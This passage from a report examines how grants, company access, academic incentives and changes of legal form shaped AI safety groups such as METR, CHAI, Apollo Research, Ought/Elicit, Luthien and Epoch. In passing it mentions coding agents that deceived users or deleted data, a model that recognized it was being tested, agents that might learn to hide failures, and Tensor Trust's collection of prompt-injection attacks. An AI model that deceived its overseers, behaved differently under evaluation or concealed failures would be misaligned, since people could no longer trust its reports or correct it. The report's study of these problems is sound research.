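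### Disputes over METR's independence

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that an independent evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on the financial part. The operational part is harder to meet for people who work in the company's offices, on its computers, and need its permission to return.

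*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by SE Gyges, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR, and accountants with personal ties like those of METR's staff would have to withdraw from an audit. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shared a research center with some of them.

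In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman argues that many of the twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes independent evaluation, share board members, former employers and donors linked to effective altruism. If he is right, a company could hire three evaluators and get much the same perspective from each. Shared donors could also narrow the questions evaluators ask, even when no company pays them.

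*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR helped investigate an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation finished. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating those companies' models.

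Paying evaluators wouldn't obviously improve matters. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and when it announced the deal, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture needs access, as METR does, and could also lose a customer. But it earns most of its income elsewhere, while an evaluation nonprofit without access would lose much of its purpose.

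METR's agenda used to concentrate on what AI agents can do, and now also covers whether they might misbehave and whether their developers would notice. The timing suggests that METR's own plans drove the change. METR proposed regular risk assessments with AI companies in its November 2025 report, before most of the new money arrived and almost a year before Anthropic offered the six desks. The change also follows advances in what the models can do, since monitoring matters more once agents can cause harm.

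Access to companies probably influences which version of a question METR can pursue. Its staff can't easily study a company's monitoring system unless the company lets them in. Secrecy also makes this influence hard to trace. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts sensitive information into six levels, and only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are examining. Outsiders and much of METR's own staff couldn't say which projects a company had declined.

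### Papers, students and computers at Berkeley

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.6 million over five years, then about $11.4 million in 2021 for another five. Few nonprofits or startups receive funding for so long, so CHAI is a useful test of whether a research agenda stays stable when funding is stable.

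CHAI's original idea was that an AI system should try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining unsure what they are. In 2017 its researchers showed mathematically why such a system might let someone switch it off. Suppose it is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to its user. Acting at once has an expected value of 1, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the system instead lets the user decide, and the user judges correctly, the user blocks the action when it is bad and the expected value rises to 5. Under that condition, the system does better by leaving the user in control.

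Researchers at CHAI were still developing this idea in 2025, when they used it to train an assistant that helps people build in Minecraft. By then, many of them had also begun working on language models. In 2023, for example, some of them released Tensor Trust, an online game in which players tried to get past each other's instructions to a chatbot. The researchers collected more than 100,000 of these attacks for others to study.

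No customer asked for that change, and the length of CHAI's main grant was the same before and after. New evidence is one explanation, because language models had become the most capable AI systems and the most likely source of danger. But academic career incentives also favored the change. A doctoral student needs several papers at leading conferences, and reviewers pay attention to the models everyone is using. Most new AI PhDs go into industry, so a student who spends five years on a theory that no company uses takes a career risk. A professor with a secure salary may be more willing to have the student take that risk than the student, who has to find a job afterward.

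Academic credit also discourages some useful work. Repeating someone else's experiment, maintaining a shared tool or showing that a promising method doesn't work can take as long as developing a new method, but usually earns less credit. These tasks are much easier to fund at a nonprofit, where a director can pay someone to do them.

A lack of computing power also limits academics to smaller models, theory and whatever companies choose to release. Governments offer some help. One program from UKRI, a UK public agency, gives researchers computing time but no money, so a lab that wins time still needs a grant to pay the engineers who run the experiments.

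University rules can both protect and restrict a lab's research agenda. The University of California generally refuses research contracts that let a sponsor block publication. This makes it harder for a company to suppress an unwelcome result from Berkeley, but it also makes Berkeley less suited to the kind of confidential work METR does inside Anthropic. A lab that can't accept confidentiality terms will tend to study released models, and may find problems only after customers are using those models.

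### The Future of Humanity Institute closes

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005. Its staff studied existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), human enhancement and, increasingly, AI. The staff included mathematicians, scientists and policy researchers, but the institute was part of the Faculty of Philosophy.

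The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was well funded when its troubles began. In 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended up to about £13.4 million for it over three years, much of it conditional on successful hiring. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on April 16, 2024. Bostrom called this "death by bureaucracy," while the university said the closure resulted from its regular reviews of how it organizes research.

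Most of the public detail about the dispute comes from FHI's side. The faculty had to administer the institute's contracts and answer for its conduct, and a group growing quickly on outside money could have been a burden for a department focused on teaching and scholarship. In January 2023, Bostrom drew wide criticism after apologizing for a racist email from the 1990s. That may have made the institute harder to defend, but it can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years earlier.

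There is little sign that FHI changed its research to please the faculty, but it did lose researchers. Its AI governance researchers left in 2021 to form an independent organization, and others took their research topics to AI companies, nonprofits and government. Legal form mattered a great deal here because the university could prevent FHI from spending money it had already raised. No faculty could have stopped an independent charity with the same donors from hiring.

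Oxford's reputation had also helped FHI in its early years, when few respected institutions took its subject seriously. A new group may therefore benefit most from a university affiliation while its topic is obscure, and from independence once it has steady donors. CHAI hasn't had a conflict of this kind, perhaps because its director was already a prominent computer science professor at Berkeley and its students were doing recognizable computer science.

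### American science funding since 2025

Public research money has become less secure in the US. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, canceled more than 1,500 grants. That year the Trump administration also proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of the cut. Researchers at the University of California sued over canceled grants, and a federal judge ordered several agencies to restore them.

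The cancellations fell heavily on education and diversity programs, and the NSF announced that it would no longer support efforts to combat misinformation if others could use them to restrict protected speech. AI remained a government priority. A computer scientist who studied AI-generated misinformation could therefore have lost a grant while a colleague working on interpretability found new money in a program such as AI Forge. If the first researcher then moved to interpretability, that would be drift caused by a public funder, without any customer or AI company involved.

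CHAI was relatively sheltered from the cuts because philanthropy paid for its core work. Labs that relied on federal money had more reason to look to companies, and Babina and colleagues' study of earlier cuts suggests that some would do so and would do less basic research as a result. It is too early to see much of this in publication records. A student who began a doctorate in 2025 may not graduate until 2030, and if a lab admitted fewer students because of the cuts, the papers that the additional students would have written will never appear in those records.

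### Grants, access and academic credit compared with sales

| What a group needs | Who can withhold it | Work it tends to favor | What reduces the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | A few large donors | Topics the donors consider important and can judge | Several donors, long and unrestricted grants |
| Access to unreleased models | AI companies | Questions the companies are willing to let outsiders ask | Legal rights of access, research on public models |
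| Academic credit | Reviewers and hiring committees | New results on popular models | Tenure, staff researchers who don't need papers |
| Sales | Customers | Problems that customers already know they have | Capital, grants, products that also produce research |

Donors are the only people in the table who may be trying to fund research because it is important, which is an advantage of grants. But a few donors fund most of the field, so their mistakes affect many groups at once, whereas one customer's bad judgment affects only its suppliers.

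Sales also give quicker and clearer feedback. A startup whose tool doesn't work usually loses its customers within a year or two, but a nonprofit with a sympathetic donor can pursue a fruitless idea for much longer. MIRI had this freedom during its engineering research, and it benefited by being able to admit failure and change its whole strategy without asking whether anyone would buy the result.

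Access to a company's models affects a narrower range of work than funding does, but money is a poor substitute for it. A group that loses a customer can look for another, and METR replaced the income it refused from AI companies many times over. But access to Gemini can't replace access to Claude in a study of how safely Anthropic runs Claude.

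## Sponsored projects and organizations that changed form

When an organization changes its legal form, researchers can compare it before and after, which is fairer than comparing a startup with an unrelated charity. But the legal form is seldom the only thing that changes. The public hospitals that went private lost government support at the same time, and a research group that becomes a company usually gains investors, a product and new staff within a few months. Plans published before the change are therefore especially useful, because the group's leaders wrote them without pressure from new investors.

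### Apollo Research under a sponsor

Apollo Research started in London in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. They wanted to detect strategic deception, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while hiding that it has others. Researchers now usually call this scheming. Apollo's agenda was half interpretability and half behavioral evaluations, which test what a model does when deception would help it. The founders planned to combine the two eventually, because they expected sufficiently capable models to fool any purely behavioral test.

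Apollo was one of seven projects that Rethink Priorities sponsored in 2023. Rethink Priorities said that each project's founders kept "autonomy and decision-making authority." Apollo estimated that it was $1.4 million short of funding for its first year. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* describes a later grant of $2,178,700.

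In Apollo's launch announcement, the founders wrote that they expected to leave their sponsor after six to twelve months and might become a public benefit corporation, depending on how much philanthropic money was available and whether they could find a product that increased safety. They preferred to be funded entirely by donors or governments, because a company's financial incentives might conflict with safety. Apollo's later explanation for becoming a company is more credible because the founders had named these conditions almost three years earlier.

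Apollo Research sold its services while it had a sponsor. In its first year, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) hired Apollo to help build tests for deceptive abilities. Apollo relied mainly on philanthropy during its sponsorship, but by the end of 2024 it also had contracts with governments and frontier AI companies. Apollo's *18-month update* (2024) reported enough money for about nine months of spending. Apollo's leaders were still looking for donors who would commit to seven-figure sums each year, and fundraising was taking time away from technical work and management.

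The same update described ambitious plans for interpretability. Most research in the field followed directions that the frontier AI companies were also pursuing, and Apollo wanted to become an independent center that improved the methods and looked for their flaws. It was seeking a large funder for this work. But Lee Sharkey, the co-founder who led it, had left for Goodfire by the time Filan (2025) interviewed him in June 2025 for *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, two other founding members who had worked on attribution-based parameter decomposition, also moved to Goodfire. Apollo's May 2026 update describes work on scheming, monitoring and governance, but does not mention an interpretability team.

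Apollo therefore lost half of its original technical agenda even though it was still a sponsored project. Money may have contributed, since Goodfire was well funded and Apollo had been looking for a funder for that half. Apollo's evaluations had also become its best-known research, which would have given its leaders a reason to concentrate on them. The other research continued at Goodfire, a company that had to find customers for it.

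### The chief executive's warning

Before Apollo became a company, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, warned other founders about two ways a safety business could go wrong.

In one scenario, a group builds a product only to pay for its research. When both need talented people, the product tends to get them because the group needs it to survive. In another, a group sets out to evaluate the most advanced models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. It then finds that only a few companies build such models, while many more would pay well for tests of less advanced systems.

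Hobbhahn also feared that leaders could easily rationalize each step. The steps could then become hard to reverse, because some investors would have joined only for the product and some employees would only want to ship it. He thought profitable safety work was possible, but only with a committed team and funders who fully accepted the mission.

Hobbhahn's later essay *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), published alongside Apollo's announcement that it was becoming a PBC, argues that some products can both make a profit and reduce the risk from AI systems able to automate safety research. Hobbhahn thought this had become more plausible since late 2024, when models began to show mild versions of failures that theorists had predicted. Businesses were now running into some of these failures too, so the problems they would pay to solve had begun to overlap with the ones that worried safety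 researchers.

His argument holds only if what a company learns from today's customers also helps control much more powerful systems. If it doesn't, he wrote, turning research into a product is a distraction. He considered monitoring AI agents the most promising case, but acknowledged that nobody had yet verified this in practice. He advised against the for-profit form for nearly all theoretical research and most governance work.

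The essay also gives a practical reason to seek investors. Hobbhahn expected that an organization could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. Even $10 million is nearly three times the two Open Philanthropy grants combined.

Hobbhahn still listed "getting pulled sideways" among the main dangers, and added new examples. AI companies that buy safety evaluations may also ask for tests of their models' capabilities or for reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks used to train models), both of which are more profitable. A group may also find that AI companies are too small a market and turn to other businesses, whose problems have no clear connection with advanced AI. He said the danger of motivated reasoning worried him personally.

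### Apollo becomes a company

On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It said demand for its work was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. Fifty Years, a venture capital firm, led the seed round. The other investors included Macroscopic Ventures, whose parent organization also gives grants for AI safety. Apollo didn't disclose the amount raised. Donors would continue to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research.

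Apollo planned to expand its research and build a separate product team, which would start with tools that monitor coding agents (AI systems that write and run software). This is close to the job separation that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, but it doesn't fully separate the incentives, because the two teams share a chief executive, a budget and investors.

The new company bought the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Apollo also designated two board seats as mission seats. In January, Apollo hadn't decided what to do with the nonprofit, but intended to spend its remaining money on the original mission, for example by supporting research on scheming.

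### Checking the warning against 2026

Apollo's first product, Watcher, came out in February 2026. It reads records of coding agents' actions and flags problems such as deception, ignored instructions and dangerous code, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026). Later versions can also block actions.

| Hobbhahn's concern | Signs of it by late 2026 | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
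| Product work takes people from research | The chief executive works on monitoring and products; Apollo is recruiting several product engineers | Apollo is also recruiting researchers and has expanded its governance work |
| Customers pull the group away from frontier AI | Watcher's users include large businesses, and anyone can use it for free | Many users run the latest coding agents; Apollo still evaluates new frontier models |
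| Research follows what sells | Monitoring has its own research team | The scheming team has moved toward more basic questions |

The second concern has the most support. In January, Apollo said it would prioritize companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, then adapt its tools for a broader market. By late 2026, Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* described Watcher as monitoring trillions of tokens a month for "agent-building scale-ups and multinational enterprises." Apollo also made Watcher free for individual developers. The examples in Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve* are mostly everyday security problems, such as leaking a password or destroying a company's servers.

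But Hobbhahn's original warning was about customers that used less advanced models, whereas Watcher supports Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Businesses that use these agents may see the same failures that concern the developers. Watching many agents at work could also give Apollo evidence of real deception that a laboratory test would miss. However, customers may not want outsiders to study records containing their private code, which could limit Apollo's use of that evidence.

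Apollo's frontier evaluations haven't slowed down. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists seven assessments of new models or pairs of models for 2025, and six between February and July 2026. The six cover four OpenAI models, Meta's Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model often recognized in early tests that it was being tested, and Apollo thought it couldn't learn much without far more work. That decision is some evidence that Apollo wasn't only trying to satisfy a client.

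The scheming team also changed its agenda in a way that revenue pressure doesn't explain well. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) made evaluations the team's second priority, behind basic research on how scheming arises during training, on the grounds that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Evaluations are the part of this research that AI companies already buy, so a team following its revenue would more likely have put them first.

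There is also evidence that Apollo didn't take up monitoring only to attract investors. In December 2024, more than a year before it changed form, Apollo planned to begin designing control methods for scheming models. A tool that blocks an agent's dangerous actions could plausibly have come from that plan. In the terms used for Tern, the plan resembles an early memo proposing the new work on its merits. But it doesn't explain why Apollo started with coding agents in ordinary businesses, which was probably to make sales.

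Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026) presents monitoring coding agents as the first of three stages. Apollo would later monitor teams of agents, then companies of them, where badly designed incentives might teach agents to hide their failures. If the product team is still selling protection against leaked passwords in 2029, that would be a sign of drift.

Staffing is harder to assess. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists Hobbhahn under "Monitoring & Product," which suggests that he spends much of his time on the product. Apollo Research listed four openings for Watcher in a 2026 recruitment notice, including one for an engineer who works directly with customers. But Hobbhahn also testified about scheming before a US Senate subcommittee in September (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*), which customers probably didn't pay him to do. Records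 of how many people worked on each project before and after January 2026 would be much better evidence than a job title.

Watcher has created a conflict of interest that Hobbhahn's warning didn't cover. In 2026 Apollo looked for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own coding agents. Watcher is a monitor that works with the same agents, so a weakness in a developer's system is also a reason to buy Watcher. Apollo therefore has a commercial incentive to find flaws, which may be useful in a tester, but also to exaggerate them.

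Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome of an evaluation and doesn't accept grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Unlike METR, Apollo generally asks those organizations to pay the market price for its work. The published rules don't mention conflicts of interest from products that compete with those of an organization Apollo is evaluating.

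In October 2026 Apollo said it was shifting its focus from testing companies' monitors from outside to placing its evaluators inside AI companies. It had been running a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators spent four months examining training, evaluations and internal use of models, according to a summary of *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This is further evidence that Apollo hasn't left frontier AI for easier customers.

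Apollo's customers have changed largely as Hobbhahn feared, but its research on scheming hasn't. Apollo changed form less than a year ago, and seed investors usually wait several years for a return, so the strongest pressure may come when it needs its next round of funding and has to show how fast Watcher is growing.

### How Ought became Elicit

Ought, a nonprofit in San Francisco, started several years before Apollo. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems on questions too hard for any one person to check. Ought's main idea, called factored cognition, was to split a hard question into small ones that someone could answer without understanding the whole. If this worked, a person could check a powerful system's reasoning one step at a time.

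Ought first tested the idea on people. In one set of experiments, programmers each worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes for a successor who had never seen it. As language models improved, Ought began using them in place of people. It also started building Elicit, which was first a forecasting tool and later an assistant for finding and summarizing scientific papers.

The product and the research supported each other for a time. In a January 2023 paper, Ought's researchers broke questions about scientific papers into smaller steps and looked for the step where a model went wrong. This raised accuracy in describing the placebo used in a medical trial from 25% to 65%. The result was useful to Elicit's customers and was also evidence about whether people can find and correct errors in an AI system's reasoning.

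In September 2023, Elicit became an independent PBC and announced $9 million in seed funding, in a round that Fifty Years also led. More than 200,000 researchers were using the product every month. The company kept Ought's mission of improving reasoning with machine learning. The announcement gave no specific reason for leaving the nonprofit, but Elicit's spending plans suggest that it wanted to be able to offer shares to investors and new employees, which a charity couldn't do. It planned to use the money to develop its product and expand its team, and it was advertising jobs for product managers and software engineers.

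Ought had also lost a possible source of further grants. The FTX Future Fund awarded it $5 million for Elicit in 2022 and collapsed that November, ten months before the spin-out. Given the timing, the collapse may have contributed to the decision, but rapid user growth could have led to the same decision even if FTX had survived.

Elicit raised another $22 million in February 2025. Since the spin-out, its public work has mostly focused on helping scientists and companies search and review research, and it seems to have published little that resembles Ought's experiments on supervising AI. It offers the strongest evidence of agenda drift among the organizations that changed form.

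Still, Ought's work began to change well before its form did. Ought was building Elicit by 2020, when it had a nonprofit board and no shareholders. At Apollo, too, the interpretability researchers left before the organization became a company. In both cases the new form may have resulted partly from a change in agenda. Looking only at the years on either side of incorporation would make the PBC form appear to have caused changes that had started earlier.

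The founders could also argue that Elicit pursues the same mission in a practical form. If better tools for reasoning help people make wise decisions about AI, millions of good literature reviews may do more good than another experiment on factored cognition. Ought's more specific claim was that AI systems are safer when people supervise their reasoning than when developers only reward correct answers. Elicit could test that claim, for example by publishing how often its many users catch errors in its intermediate steps. If it doesn't, the commercial product has replaced that part of the research.

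### An accelerator that required a company

Luthien, a small group that builds safeguards for AI agents, started as a nonprofit. It formed a PBC to join Seldon Lab, a startup accelerator in San Francisco that accepted only for-profits. The program ran from January to April 2026.

Luthien's founders gave other reasons. Businesses were adopting coding agents quickly, and the founders wanted to release products as soon as possible but found grant cycles slower than the market they were trying to influence. They were also still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donations to the nonprofit would be tax-deductible. A new charity can wait months for that decision, while a founder can usually incorporate a Delaware company in days.

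Luthien's conversion is a clear example of funding determining form, but weaker evidence that funding changed the agenda. Luthien described the conversion as a faster way to carry out its existing plan. Finding out whether the accelerator changed that plan would require comparing Luthien's 2025 grant applications with its products a year after the program. It would also help to know how many applicants refused to become companies and so never appeared among Seldon Lab's startups.

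Luthien's change was legally simpler than Apollo's. Luthien discussed existing grants with each supporter. It didn't have to transfer intellectual property from the nonprofit, because the founders had assigned their work directly to the PBC when they incorporated it. That works only if the founders personally owned the work. If a charity has paid employees to write software, the charity normally owns the software, and the new company has to buy it.

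### Epoch AI stays a nonprofit

Epoch AI, another of Rethink Priorities' sponsored projects, studies trends in AI, such as the growth in computing power used to train models. In 2023 its director, Jaime Sevilla, said the sponsor had saved the team hundreds of hours on operations. Epoch left in 2025 and became an independent nonprofit, so it had no investors to satisfy, but money from one customer still caused trouble.

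In November 2024, while it was still a sponsored project, Epoch released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark, but the contract barred Epoch from saying so until OpenAI announced its o3 model the following month. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. OpenAI owned 300 of the problems and could see most of the solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch kept back the solutions to 50 problems to check for unfair scores. Epoch later admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

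Measuring AI progress was already Epoch's purpose, so the project wasn't agenda drift. OpenAI's funding affected who owned the work and what Epoch could disclose. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, OpenAI was a customer buying a particular project, and Epoch's nonprofit status didn't make the terms more open.

In April 2025, three Epoch researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize, which builds reinforcement learning environments and aims eventually to automate all work. Its backers included Patrick Collison and Daniel Gross, who had also invested in Conjecture. Hobbhahn expected reinforcement learning environments to be one of the products that would draw safety companies away from their original focus.

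Epoch kept its agenda because the people who wanted to build something else had to leave. Its nonprofit form may have helped, since it was poorly suited to a venture that needed investors. But donors who had supported Epoch to inform decisions about AI risk had also unintentionally helped train the founders of a company that speeds up automation. The founders' beliefs may explain why they started it better than money does, since they had publicly argued that rapid automation would bring enormous economic benefits.

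A comparison of Epoch in 2024 and 2026 would show a stable research agenda and miss Mechanize altogether.

### What sponsorship protects

A sponsored project can't sell shares, so no investor can demand growth from it, but customers and donors can still put pressure on it. While Rethink Priorities housed them, Apollo sold evaluations, Epoch sold a benchmark, and both depended on large donors. A sponsor that leaves decisions to the founders, as Rethink Priorities does, also won't stop them from changing their agenda.

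Sponsorship mainly postponed Apollo's choice of form. Apollo planned to be sponsored for at most a year but stayed for more than two and a half. In December 2024 it expected to leave within months as a nonprofit. Its own foundation had just gained nonprofit status in the US, and Apollo hoped independence would lower its costs and give it a governance structure suited to its work.

Delay can be valuable in itself. Suppose founders think there is a 30% chance that customers will want a product that really improves safety, in which case a company would do 10 units more good than a charity. Otherwise customers will pull the company sideways, and it will do 2 units less. Becoming a company immediately has an expected value of

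*0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6*

If the founders wait until they know what customers want, they can remain a charity in the bad case. Suppose waiting costs 1 unit in lost growth. The expected value is then

*0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2*

Waiting is better if the delay loses less than 1.4 units. Apollo seems to have benefited from waiting. In 2023 it could only guess what it might sell, but by 2026 businesses were using coding agents that sometimes deceived them or deleted their data. Conjecture, a company from the start, released a transcription service within about a year.

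The calculation assumes that founders will recognize the bad case. Hobbhahn worries that motivated reasoning may keep them from doing so, especially after years of tiring fundraising. Waiting also helps only until the group converts, because conversion is hard to reverse. A charity can sell its work to a company and keep the money for its mission, but a company that wants to become a charity again has to persuade its investors to give up their shares or find someone to buy them out.

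### Selling a charity's work to a company

American charities sometimes sell a large part of their operations to a company. *Key Legal Considerations in Nonprofit Spinout Transactions* (Santos, Irvin and Rajiyah, 2025) gives several reasons, including the need for more capital than donors can provide and competition for employees who expect shares. In one example, First Street Foundation sold a majority stake in its climate-risk business in a deal valued at $21 million.

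A typical sale involves these steps:

1. An independent firm values the assets.
2. The charity decides whether to accept cash, shares, a share of future revenue or some combination, worth at least as much as the valuation.
3. Directors who won't join the company or profit from the sale negotiate for the charity and vote on it.
4. The charity notifies the state attorney general, who may have to approve the sale.
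5. The charity decides whether to continue its own work or give the proceeds to another charity.

The third step is awkward for a research group of ten in which everyone expects to join the new company. A fiscal sponsor can help because its directors normally don't join. Outside directors can also help an independent nonprofit in this way if they have no stake in the buyer.

The rules also bar insiders (founders, senior managers and large donors) from receiving part of the price the buyer pays. If the charity controls the new company, the IRS's limits on pay can still apply to insiders for five years after they leave the charity. According to Santos and colleagues, those limits don't apply to the company's managers if the charity owns less than half of it. A founder may therefore end up with valuable shares in the company, provided the charity received a fair price for what it sold.

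A fair price for a research group's assets may be small. Suppose a charity has spent $4 million on research. Most of the results are in public papers, and a valuation firm prices the remaining software at $300,000. The company pays that amount, and all ten researchers resign to join it. The charity has followed the rules, but the price covers only what it owned, not the loss of the people who made the research valuable. Paying fair value keeps charitable money in charitable use but does not keep the company on the same research agenda.

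### Mission seats and founder control

| Safeguard | What it can block | Who can remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's mission seats | A board decision, if enough other directors agree | By default, holders of most of the voting shares |
| Luthien's extra votes for founders | Investors' attempts to replace the board | The founders, by selling shares or accepting new terms |
| Fair-value purchase | A cheap transfer of the charity's assets to insiders | Nobody at the company; regulators enforce it |

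Apollo's mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a mandate that lets them put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who risked losing his OpenAI shares when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He seems unlikely to approve a harmful plan just because it is profitable, but his record is not evidence of how his successors would act.

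Kokotajlo holds one of three seats, so the other two directors can outvote him. Apollo has designated the third and sixth seats as mission seats. If the board grows to five, it will have one mission director, with a fifth of the votes. At six, it will have two, with a third of the votes again, and they could normally block a proposal by persuading one colleague, because a tie normally defeats it. Apollo could therefore weaken the safeguard by stopping at five seats.

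Apollo's announcement didn't specify who can remove a mission director. Delaware law generally lets the holders of a majority of voting shares remove any director, with or without cause. If a company's charter lets a separate class of shares elect a particular director, only that class can remove that director without cause. A mission seat is therefore much stronger if an independent trust or charity holds such a class. If ordinary shareholders elect the director, they can replace one who opposes them with someone more agreeable.

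Luthien's charter allows for the stronger version. An outside body would elect one director, an arrangement Luthien compares to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline, so for now the seat can't block anything. Meanwhile, its founders control the company through shares with seven votes each. If investors' shares have one vote each and the founders own a fraction *f* of all shares, the founders' share of the votes is

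*7f/(1 + 6f)*

If founders' shares carry seven votes each and all other shares carry one, founders who own 20% of the shares cast about 64% of the votes, and they keep a majority as long as they own more than 12.5%. If they start with the whole company and each funding round reduces their stake by a fifth, they lose their majority in the tenth round, rather than in the fourth as they would with ordinary shares.

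Such control gives the mission some protection from investors, though they can still bargain for vetoes over important decisions or refuse to provide more money. It does not protect the mission from the founders. Conjecture's founders had full control of their company and still moved toward developer tools. Luthien's two founders have signed pledges to the mission, but only someone with the legal right to enforce those pledges could hold them to it.

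PBC status seems to be only a small disadvantage for startups. In a comment on Hobbhahn's essay, someone from the safety startup Fulcrum Research reported that no investor in its seed round had cared about the status. That is good for founders, but it may also mean that investors don't expect the status to constrain them.

Apollo has used the fair-value procedure, with no publicly known challenge to the price. Mission seats and founder control don't seem to have been publicly tested at any small AI safety organization. A real test would be a lucrative contract that the mission director opposed and the other directors wanted, but outsiders might never hear about it because board meetings are private.

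## What founders, investors and critics say

Founders of AI safety groups get much of their advice about legal form from essays and forum debates. People who favor companies argue that customers give better feedback than grantmakers, and that more venture capital is available than philanthropic money and it arrives faster. Critics reply that customers pay for what benefits them, while much of the benefit of safety work goes to other people.

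### Feedback from customers

Some researchers can't tell whether they are making progress on the whole alignment problem. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024), an essay from the software consultancy AE Studio, advises them to choose a smaller problem and find out what customers think of their solution. *AI Safety Needs Startups* (2026) similarly argues that a company soon learns whether anyone wants its product, while a nonprofit can continue for years by persuading grantmakers and other researchers.

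Carol, who works at Manifund, argues in *Don't default to nonprofit* that donors usually give feedback only when a group raises money, every 3 to 12 months. Carol adds that grantmakers have to guess what would be good for other people, including people in the future, whereas customers know what they want for themselves.

The history of AI safety groups gives this argument only limited support. MIRI did spend years on engineering research that largely failed, but Conjecture recognized that its early work was weak before it released a product.

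Customers are also better judges of some products than of others. A business that buys a filter for private data will probably notice if data still leaks, but one that buys a test for scheming can't easily find out whether a model that passed would deceive someone a year later. AE Studio concedes in a footnote to its essay that a company guided by customers is grounded in "your society's perception of reality" rather than in reality itself.

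Many startups have few customers to learn from. The founder of Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, says the safety market is very small and that venture capital exists to fund such long-term bets. Carol acknowledges that a company without revenue depends on the trust of investors instead of grantmakers. It could therefore pursue a bad idea as long as its investors remain hopeful, as a nonprofit can with a loyal donor.

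*AI Safety Needs Startups* also argues that mission drift is often "a feature rather than a bug" if the original mission was poor. This treats weak sales as evidence about the mission. But if the researchers at Tern, the hypothetical deception group, found no buyers, they would learn that businesses don't want to pay for deception research, not how dangerous deception is.

### How much money, and how fast

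*AI Safety Needs Startups* estimates that venture capitalists invested about $190 billion in AI in 2025, more than 300 times the AI safety philanthropy that Manifund lists for the year. Very little of that venture capital went to safety companies.

New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* counts 33 deals worth just over $817 million between the start of 2025 and March 2026. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts $439 million in the first five months of 2026. These totals imply roughly $400 million for 2025, less than philanthropists gave. But Paladin Capital Group's *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025* reports more than $927 million for that year under the wider label "AI Safety, Security and Assurance," so whether venture capital provided more than philanthropy depends on how much security software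 counts as safety.

A few companies received most of the venture money. In early 2026, Goodfire and LMArena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, raised $150 million each, and the security company WitnessAI raised $58 million. The other six deals totaled $81 million.

Philanthropy may also overtake venture capital on either count, since Manifund expects about $1.8 billion in philanthropic funding in 2026. A grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy told Carol that the near future might therefore be the easiest time ever to start an ambitious nonprofit. Carol doubted that more money would speed up grants, because grantmakers may hesitate mainly out of fear of funding harmful or weak projects. One of Carol's colleagues described "funder chicken," in which two funders each ask why the other isn't paying while the applicant waits for weeks or months. Comparing applicants' waiting times in 2025 and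 2027 would show whether larger budgets shorten them.

Carol's strongest argument for companies is that they can grow much larger than charities. A US donor who pays 37% income tax can give 59% more to a charity than to a company at the same cost, because gifts to the charity are deductible. Carol thinks an extra 10% chance of growing to ten times the size is worth far more than this tax advantage.

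The arithmetic favors the company only if it stays on its mission as it grows. Suppose the company starts at size 1 and the charity, thanks to the deduction, at 1.59. The company has a 90% chance of staying the same size and a 10% chance of growing to 10, so its expected size is 1.9. If *s* is the share of its work that a large company devotes to the original problem, the expected amount of work on that problem is

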